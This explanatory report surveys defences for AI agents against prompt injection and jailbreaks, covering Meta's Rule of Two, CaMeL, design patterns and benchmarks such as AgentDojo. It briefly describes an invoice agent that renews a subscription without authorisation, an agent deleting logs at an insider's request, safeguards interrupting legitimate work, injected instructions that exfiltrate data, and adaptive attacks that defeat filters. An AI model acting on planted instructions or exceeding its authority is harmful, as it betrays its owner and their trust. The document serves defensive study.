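Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

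- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking) or communicate externally.

A new session starts without any of the earlier text in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

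Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker tries to use against its owner by sending a spam message. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, so the attack never reaches the model. Alternatively, the assistant can run in a test environment with no real data, so an attack that reaches the model has no private data to expose. A third option is to let the assistant read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. All three designs satisfy the rule, but the second would be of little use to someone who needs help with their real email.

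Soon after praising the rule, Willison added a correction (also posted as simonw, 2025). Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, but that pair can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads a public forum and can post there might publish something libelous. Willison conceded that making an exception for the pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

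Meta itself says the rule is not enough protection, since an agent that follows it can still give a false answer and a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't distinguish an agent that can spend £5 from one that can spend £5 million, so a deployer still has to work out how strong its controls should be.

The third rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. David C recommends it as attractively simple. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger cannot search the owner's mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email cannot search it either. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem, because the attacker gains no privileges by going through the assistant.

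The third rule also covers a case that the others can miss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to alter files. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. No data leaves, so the trifecta does not apply. A developer who counts all staff requests as trustworthy input could believe that the agent satisfies Meta's rule. Under the third rule, the agent could not delete the logs because the insider has no permission to delete them.

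But the software needs to know whose text the model is reading, which is hard to determine when a web page includes comments or a colleague's email quotes a stranger. Applying the rule strictly also makes the assistant much less useful. For example, it could not check its owner's calendar after reading a client's request for a meeting. Lowering privileges partway through a session does not erase what the model has already read, so confidential text could still appear in a reply to a stranger. Some attackers also need no extra privileges. A supplier, for example, is entitled to submit invoices and may need only a false one to commit fraud.

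### A fuller method from Singapore

The short rules help a developer spot dangerous designs but do not rank risks or match them to controls. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has a more thorough method called the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes its three starting points: an agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), the design of the system around them, and the agent's capabilities. A capability is something the agent can do by itself, such as search the internet, run code or make a payment.

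The organisation works out how each of these could fail. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The organisation then names the resulting harm, such as a data breach or a fraudulent transaction, and enters the risk in a register. Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register manageable, but it could exclude a new kind of attack until somebody publishes an example.

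GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* links 46 documented risks to controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls as written, should adopt or sensibly adapt level 1 controls, and should consider level 2 controls, especially for high-risk systems. For prompt injection through malicious websites, the two level 0 controls are using a structured search service instead of scraping web pages and screening inputs for attacks. Favouring results from verified, high-quality sites is a level 1 control.

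The register covers dangers that the short rules do not, such as a tool that fails to check a user's permissions. It also places fewer requirements on simple systems, because an agent without internet access can skip the entry on websites. But each control has a fixed level, which does not rise with the amount at stake. An agent that searches the web for recipes has the same two mandatory controls as one that searches it before trading shares. One of those controls is a filter, which GovTech Singapore concedes may miss new attacks.

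Assessing capabilities one by one can also miss risks that arise only when an agent combines them. GovTech Singapore lists these composite risks among those that may remain after an organisation has applied the controls. The trifecta and Meta's rule are good for finding such combinations, so a deployer could use them first and then go through the register for everything else.

### Jailbreaks and capability thresholds

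None of the three short rules prevents a jailbreak in which the answer itself is the harm. For these jailbreaks, the choice of controls depends on who the users are and what the model could give them that they could not get otherwise. An anonymous member of the public can try again under a new name, whereas an employee risks dismissal. A chatbot that repeats something offensive may embarrass its deployer, but it gives the user no new ability. A model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems could let an ordinary criminal do something few people can.

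A deployer can judge what its system adds to the underlying model, such as internal documents or the authority to offer discounts. The deployer can rarely judge whether the model could help with a cyberattack, so it depends on the supplier for that assessment. Some suppliers set capability thresholds in advance and apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that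 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor.

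On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not refuse the other 8.5%, and a determined user can make many requests. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitoring, and acts against abusive accounts.

These access limits are weaker than removing an email assistant's permission to send. OpenAI's description of its safeguards suggests that the general version keeps much of the underlying ability and relies on refusals and classifiers to restrict it, so a successful jailbreak could still expose some of it. Separate access for defenders does make strict refusals easier to justify, because people with a legitimate need can use that access instead.

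The safeguards still disrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they could interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's API stops. A company that builds an agent on Astra therefore has to plan for tasks that stop before they finish.

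A capability threshold lets a supplier act before anyone has misused the model. But OpenAI itself wrote this threshold, ran the evaluations and decided its safeguards were sufficient. Like the EU's code of practice, the threshold covers only severe harm, so the deployer has to handle rude or misleading answers.

### Three systems worked through

Suppose a museum's website has a public question-answering bot that has no tools and answers from published visitor information. The untrusted content is whatever visitors type, and an attacker who fully controlled the bot would gain no private data and could take no action. The worst outcomes are an offensive answer that a visitor shares online and a false promise about refunds. The museum can keep secrets out of the system prompt, rely on the supplier's standard safeguards and cap usage so that nobody can run up a large bill. The potential harm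 is too small to justify having a person approve every answer.

The second system is an assistant that reads outside email for a company's staff and can reply on their behalf. It receives 20,000 emails a month, and the company estimates that 1 in 10,000 is hostile, or two a month. If 5% of hostile emails succeed and each success costs £50,000, the expected loss is £5,000 a month (2 × 0.05 × £50,000), or £60,000 a year.

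The company now stops the assistant from sending anything, so staff send its drafts themselves. The software also blocks remote images and links that the assistant generates, since these could carry data out. A hijacked assistant can still mislead its owner with a false summary, so the company puts the loss from each successful attack at £2,000. The expected loss falls to £2,400 a year.

The 5% is the least certain of these figures, because attackers who adapt to a defence have usually beaten it. The company can therefore repeat the calculation assuming that every hostile email succeeds.

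| | Loss per success | Yearly loss at 5% success | Yearly loss at 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant can send | £50,000 | £60,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Assistant cannot send | £2,000 | £2,400 | £48,000 |

Removing the assistant's ability to send cuts the loss by a factor of 25 at either success rate. Even if every attack succeeds, the company loses less with the restricted assistant than with the unrestricted one at a 5% success rate. A filter would have to hold the success rate at 0.2% to bring the unrestricted assistant's yearly loss down to £2,400, and the company would need to trust that the rate would hold against attackers who had not yet tried.

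The comparison depends on the two estimates of loss. If the company overlooks another way for data to leave, a successful attack could still cost £50,000. The estimates should also include harm to people outside the company. An average can make the risk seem smaller than it is. With 24 independent hostile emails a year and a 5% success rate, the unrestricted assistant has about a 71% chance of at least one £50,000 loss in a year (1 − 0.95²⁴).

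The third system is a procurement agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. It has all three properties in Meta's rule, so Meta would require supervision. The agent has to make payments to do its job, but the company can limit them. Suppose the payment system lets the agent pay only suppliers already on file, up to £500 a time and £2,000 a day, and finance staff check its payments every working morning. An attacker who took over after Friday's check could spend £6,000 before anyone looked, at £2,000 a day on Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Without the daily limit, the attacker could keep making £500 payments all weekend.

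These caps do not stop every unwanted payment. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The company can prevent this by allowing payment only against an existing purchase order and sending any new commitment to a person.

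The amount of human involvement also differs between the systems. DIGIT reports that the NCSC distinguishes between systems whose actions people approve beforehand, systems that people monitor and can intervene in, and systems that run without human review, with the choice depending on the possible consequences. The museum bot can run without review. Staff approve everything before the email assistant sends it. For the procurement agent, staff monitor small payments and approve large ones, though how well this works depends on how carefully they read the requests.

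| System | Worst case | Access removed or limited | Other controls | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum bot | Offensive or false answers | No tools or private data | Supplier's safeguards, usage cap, a way to report bad answers | Head of visitor services |
| Email assistant | Theft of the mailbox, fraud in the owner's name | No sending or deleting, no remote images or generated links | Staff send drafts, logs of what it reads, a filter if worth the cost | Head of the department that uses it |
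| Procurement agent | Fraudulent payments, altered contracts | Known suppliers and matching purchase orders only, spending caps, no contract changes | Approval for large payments and new commitments, daily checks, short-lived credentials | Finance director |

### What the controls cost

Removing the email assistant's ability to send also costs staff time. If staff send 1,000 drafts a month themselves and each takes half a minute, that adds just over eight hours of work a month. At £30 an hour, this costs £3,000 a year, far less than the £57,600 that the restriction is expected to save. The restriction would still be worthwhile at any attack success rate above about 0.3%.

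The case for adding a filter is less clear. Suppose it wrongly holds back 1% of harmless emails, about 200 a month, and someone spends three minutes releasing each one. That work takes ten hours a month and costs £3,600 a year. Once the assistant cannot send, the expected loss from injections at 5% success is only £2,400 a year, so even a filter that stopped every injection would cost more than it saved. It would save money only if more than 7.5% of attacks succeeded without it. The company therefore needs a good estimate of the success rate before it buys the filter, though a rough one is enough for deciding to remove the assistant's ability to send.

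Some drawbacks of controls are harder to measure. A filter may delay an urgent message, and restrictions may remove the feature that made an agent useful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards makes an agent less convenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. OpenAI also warns that users may turn to tools with less oversight if controls make legitimate work difficult. For example, a control that slows down a company's assistant makes data less safe if it leads an employee to paste confidential emails into a personal chatbot instead.

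### When permissions grow after approval

Controls that suit a system when it is approved may no longer be adequate if the system later gains more access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an example involving a procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

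Part of this failure was present from the start. An inventory of the agent's possible actions would have shown that it could both change contracts and approve payments, and a deployer who assumed the worst case would have limited one or both.

Later changes to the system need other measures. Approval can be limited to a fixed list of inputs, data and actions, with software refusing anything else. OpenAI notes that an update may let a read-only connector write, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking authorisation at every request instead of once at startup, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Expiry dates on standing permissions also help, because unused access lapses unless someone renews it.

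Even so, a review that starts only when permissions change would miss part of the scenario, because other agents began trusting the procurement agent's outputs without any change to its permissions. The owner therefore also needs to check regularly which people and systems rely on the agent.

Regular reviews take time, and a busy owner may renew an agent's permissions without reading the list. A spending cap in the payment system offers some protection because the agent's owner does not control it. Even if the agent gains new tools every month, it cannot spend more than £2,000 a day until someone in finance raises the limit.

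## Arguments from system design

A spending cap in a payment system limits what a procurement agent can spend, whatever the agent reads. Evaluators can establish this without attacking the agent. They use a design argument, inferring from how the system works what an attacker cannot make it do.

A language model only produces text. The email assistant sends an email when ordinary software finds a request to send in that text and passes the message to a mail server. Once the company has removed the sending function and the mail server credentials from that software, nothing the model writes can send an email.

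A test supports a weaker conclusion than an argument from system design. Even if 1,000 attacks fail, the next one may succeed, whereas the design argument also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only the outcome that follows from the facts about the system. If an assistant has no function for sending email, no email can leave through it, but a remote image could still carry data out.

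Many people want an assistant that can send email, so researchers have designed agents that keep such powers while ordinary software limits how outside text can affect their use.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), one of the best-known of these designs. CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes the mechanism in detail. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to Julie, a colleague.

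1. The planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the notes under a variable name, so the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
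4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy written in code. A policy might forbid emailing anything derived from private data to a person with no right to read it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, the second model may well follow it and write an odd summary. But that model cannot send anything, and the program's only sending step is addressed to Julie.

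The tags and the policy guard against a subtler attack. If the manager had asked the program to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, it would have to take the address from the notes, where an attacker could have put their own. The program would then run as planned but send the summary to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, explains that Willison's pattern protects the plan but leaves this gap, which CaMeL closes by checking the tags when the program calls a tool.

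CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside data cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain, and that every call complies with the policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first property control-flow integrity. Outside data can still determine which branch of the program runs. If the program alerts the company's lawyers whenever the notes mention a dispute, an attacker can trigger the alert by mentioning one in them.

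### Results and costs

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

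The reason no attacks succeeded against CaMeL matters more than the number itself. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though they caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded. CaMeL's result comes with an explanation of why differently worded attacks should also fail, and other researchers can check that explanation for mistakes.

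Later studies found larger drops in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The researchers set no policies, so a deployer whose policy also refuses some legitimate calls could see a larger drop. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five mostly small models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the five.

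Weak models have trouble writing the programs CaMeL needs. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 openly available models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. Their lighter design guarantees that injected text cannot add an action that changes or sends something, and that no such action uses a recipient, amount or destination the user did not state. It does not ask the model to write any security rules. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens.

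CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which compared it with simple filters and prompt-based defences, attributes the delay to the length of the programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes the whole plan, including loops and branches, before the system looks at the screen.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

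CaMeL is one example of the wider principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to apply this principle, each of which limits what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | Freedom the agent loses | What an attacker may still do |
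|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Handling requests outside the list, reacting to results | Trigger an unwanted action on the list by altering the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Changing course after reading | Alter the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
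| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Reasoning freely across documents | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside data only by variable name | Planning around what the data contains | Alter the data behind the name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrives (CaMeL's approach) | Taking steps the program did not foresee | Alter the data the program passes on |
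| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Fitting the answer to the user's exact words | Influence the query the model made from the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email and calendar assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to John's address. A malicious calendar invitation can change what John reads but cannot add another recipient. The assistant loses little usefulness from this restriction, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what outsiders write. The plan still needs some flexibility. For example, to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must send an unknown number of emails to people it has yet to identify.

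A harder request is to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the user has already approved the attacker as the recipient. A hidden instruction could make the assistant search for additional sensitive material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Neither a fixed plan nor a dual LLM prevents this, and a user who checks the draft could miss it. A policy against sending private data to outsiders would stop the leak, but it would also block legitimate replies that contain private data. The deployer could instead limit the loss by restricting which folders the assistant may search for a reply.

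### What the guarantees assume

All such guarantees depend on the policy being right, because even faultless software will enforce a bad rule. Ma and colleagues consider CaMeL immune to reworded attacks only if its policies are specified correctly. A policy that allows every employee to receive every file will let an injection send salary records to the wrong colleague. Letting the model write the policy is risky. Xu and colleagues tested three other defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules and software enforces them. For the three defences, the rules let attacks through on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models. Most of these models were small, so larger ones may write better rules.

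The labels on data must also be correct. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious web page, the planning model processes it as part of the request. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, say that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how labels are assigned. One of these systems treats unlabelled data as trusted.

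The software can also label a value incorrectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) analysed mathematically how information flows in such agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one of its criticisms, that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email's author determined the result.

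Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the result in its message to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The data leaked even though all three agents worked as designed.

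The researchers proved that any such hierarchy with a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness, provided its agents are flexible enough to combine tools in ordinary ways. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately and uses software to refuse any instruction containing tool output. On the adapted AgentDojo tasks, the average attack success rate per attacked task fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and to zero with the remedy. A deployer who saw only the 0.2% might have attributed it to chance, but the proof shows a flaw that an attacker could look for.

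The guarantees also assume that every route out of the system passes through the check. An agent with a command line and an internet connection could bypass a policy that covers only its email tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways for information to leak indirectly, one of which relies on an error the attacker triggers. If a program stops only when a private value is above a certain number, anyone who can see whether its later steps happened learns something about the value.

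Finally, the guarantees assume that the harm takes the form of an action.

### Theft, false summaries and forbidden text

Data theft requires a transfer, which software can block by comparing where the data came from with where it is going, without interpreting the text. When a manager asks an assistant to summarize some notes, a misleading summary involves no forbidden transfer. If an injection makes the summary falsely claim that the board approved a payment, tags recording the data's origin will correctly trace the claim to the notes, but they can't show that it is false. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from their goals.

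A fixed plan can let errors through even when there is no attack. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the answer, so it sometimes carried on with the wrong figures.

CaMeL is less suited to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, because it treats the user's request as trusted and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A request for forbidden instructions can produce a valid program whose only step is to answer the question, with no suspicious tool call for a policy to block.

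Design still helps when a jailbreak is meant to trigger an action. A customer may get a shop's chatbot to try to cancel someone else's order, but the order system can reject the request unless the customer has logged in to the account that placed it. A few systems can also restrict the text itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model only finds relevant passages in an approved leaflet, and the software displays them word for word. No jailbreak can make this chatbot insult a patient or recommend a rival's drug, though a user might still get it to leave out a warning. This design also prevents it from explaining anything in its own words. A chatbot that writes its own answers has no comparable guarantee, so its deployer needs evidence from tests and from use.

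### Proving that a rule holds

A deployer who relies on a deterministic control has to show that the control's assumptions hold in the deployed system. Narisetty and colleagues use a checklist from the 1970s for a "reference monitor", a component that checks every access against a policy. The monitor must always run, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

A reviewer of the procurement agent in the previous section would first inspect the configuration. They would list every credential the agent holds and confirm that each route to the company's money goes through the payment system that applies the caps. They would also check who can raise a cap and confirm that the agent cannot.

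The next step is to test that the payment system refuses forbidden actions. The tester should send requests directly to the payment system with the agent's credentials, as if an attacker had taken over the agent completely. Persuading the model to overspend would be a poorer test, because if the model declined, the cap would not be tested. Useful requests include a payment of £501, a payment to an unknown supplier and a fifth payment of £500 on the same day. Once the agent has spent £1,500, the tester can also submit two £500 payments simultaneously, since software that checks both before recording either could exceed the £2,000 limit. An ordinary payment should go through, to show that the system does not refuse everything.

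Repeating the same request hundreds of times adds little evidence, because the rule should produce the same result each time. The tests need to cover every rule, every route and the values just above and below each limit, and a single forbidden payment that succeeds disproves the claim.

CaMeL is harder to verify than a spending cap because the reviewer has to examine the interpreter, the policies and how data is labelled. Garby and colleagues note that designers often relax guarantees like CaMeL's to keep a system usable, and say a reviewer must scrutinise those relaxations. CaMeL checks its policies only while a program runs, and *CaMeLoT* proposes adding static verification, which checks the program before it starts.

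All of this evidence describes one configuration. A new tool or a broader credential can open a route that the reviewer never saw, and connecting a second agent can remove the labels. After any of these changes, the system needs a new inspection and another run of the refusal tests. Software can run the tests and compare the current permissions with the approved list. Replacing the model affects this evidence less, because the payment cap stays the same with any model, but measurements of how often the previous model resisted injections may no longer apply.

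### Are such agents too limited?

The main objection to these designs is that they make agents too rigid for real work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily errands that require an agent to change its plan, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, while undefended agents completed between 10% and 60%. Li and colleagues also found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so CaMeL's 77% comes mostly from tasks that suit it.

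The result shows that CaMeL cannot do this kind of task, but not how common such tasks are, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out a design that pauses for approval when it needs a new step. The undefended agents' flexibility also left them open to attack, and attackers succeeded in 12% to 38% of cases.

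A deployer can estimate the loss by sorting its tasks into the three kinds that Ma and colleagues distinguish, according to how much the user leaves to outside content. In the first kind, the user specifies everything, as in a request to change an address to one the user types. In the second, outside content supplies some details, as in a request to pay the bill in a certain file, where the file gives the amount and the payee. CaMeL can plan for this, but Xu and colleagues' stricter design cannot make the payment, because the user never stated the amount. In the third, outside content determines the actions themselves, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, so no plan can exist before the agent reads the page. Attacks succeed most often on requests of the third kind, because a planted instruction looks just like a legitimate item on the list.

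The objection therefore shows that CaMeL is not a suitable design for every agent, but it is a weak objection to a restricted agent with a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific applications for this reason. A company could use a strictly limited assistant to send email and a separate agent, with no access to private data, for open-ended web research.

Some designs let an agent depart from its plan if a model approves the change. One of them, DRIFT, completed 30% to 37% of Li and colleagues' tasks with the three stronger models, and attacks succeeded in 1% to 3% of cases. But an attacker may be able to fool the approving model, so the deployer has to measure how often that happens.

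## Controlled tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Some controls are probabilistic, such as filters and models that approve changes to an agent's plan. Testers cannot determine how often such a control fails from its design, so they have to attack it repeatedly and count the failures. Automated tests make this practical by running an agent through hundreds of simulated tasks, with instructions planted in the material it reads.

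The count depends on how the tester chooses the attacks. A fixed test uses a set list of attacks written without regard to the control under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the control responds and revises the attack.

### How an automated test is built

AgentDojo, the benchmark that researchers used to test CaMeL, has simulated environments, each with tools the agent can call and a stored state, such as an inbox or a list of payments. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built each AgentDojo test case by pairing an ordinary user request, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The tester plants an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal where an outsider could have written it and where the agent will read it while working for the user.

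The banking environment has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, so pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. Doing the same within each of the four environments gives 629 cases from a total of 97 user tasks and 27 goals.

When the agent stops, ordinary software inspects the state. If money has gone to the attacker's account, the attack succeeded. A separate check shows whether the agent paid the bill. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

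The checks produce three figures. The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of those cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. If the agent pays the bill but also sends money to the attacker, the case counts as both a successful attack and a failed task. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.

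A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent was unable to do what the attacker wanted. In Debenedetti and colleagues' 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo's testers can check for this by giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot do the task even then, its failure under attack doesn't show whether it can resist the attack.

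By June 2026, the AgentDojo benchmark had grown to more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals. A version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds an environment in which the agent uses a command line. Two results reported on AgentDojo may therefore come from different sets of cases.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

AgentDojo includes fixed attacks, but its designers expected other researchers to add adaptive ones, since it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any given attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

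*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against seven defences on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

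The choice of test cases may also explain part of the gap. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. They chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The adaptive attackers therefore had easier targets as well as the chance to revise their attacks.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids this problem. The table gives average success rates over several attack methods on Qwen3-4B.

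| Defence | Fixed attacks (420 cases) | Adaptive attacks (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's actions with those of a second run | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 3.5% | 12.5% |

PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks by 90% but did not reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about 60%. A deployer who saw only the results for fixed attacks would have thought the three defences were about equally good.

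*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It used the same 13 datasets for both, so the choice of datasets cannot explain the difference. PISanitizer, a defence that tries to remove injected instructions before the model reads the text, held two fixed attacks to average success rates of 4% and 11%. An adaptive attack against it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence.

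Fixed tests are still useful for rejecting controls, since a filter that misses well-known attacks is hardly worth testing further. These tests are also easy enough to repeat after every software update, to catch a control that has stopped working. But a good result only justifies moving on to adaptive tests.

Even adaptive tests cannot prove that a defence is robust, as Nasr and colleagues point out. At most, a tester can report that a serious attempt to break it failed. Nasr and colleagues also developed their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. None of their six adaptive attack methods succeeded against it in more than 10% of cases. RETA did better than the older defences, but the same researchers built it, chose the attacks and decided how long to run them. Someone with more time, or with a reason to want RETA to fail,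 might break it more often.

### Changing the benchmark or the entry point

Geng and colleagues built PIArena, a platform for running the same defences on many benchmarks. One defence, PISanitizer, cut the attack success rate from 72% to 3% on SEP, a benchmark of general language tasks, and from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo. But on test cases from WASP, in which the model reads web pages, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with PISanitizer and 37% without it. PromptGuard, a detector that rejects suspicious text, stopped every attack on SEP but let 22% succeed on AgentDojo.

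These benchmarks differ in their tasks, their attacks and sometimes the model under test, so readers cannot tell from the figures why a defence failed. For a deployer, a result on question answering is weak evidence about an agent that browses the web.

A defence's effectiveness also depends on the attacker's goal. In one of PIArena's tests, the attacker planted false information just to make the model give a false answer. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. A filter that looks for instructions has little to detect in a document that merely contains a false statement.

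Even within one benchmark, results can depend on where the planted text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo with identical planted text in two places. The text was in a tool's output, the usual place, in half of the runs and in the tool's description in the other half. The model reads this description to learn what the tool does, and an outside company may have written it.

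Moving the attack text between tool outputs and tool descriptions changed which model looked safer in 35 of 78 model pairs (44.9%). Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. A deployer who tested only tool outputs would have judged Gemini-3-Flash much safer, even if it planned to connect the model to tools from unknown developers.

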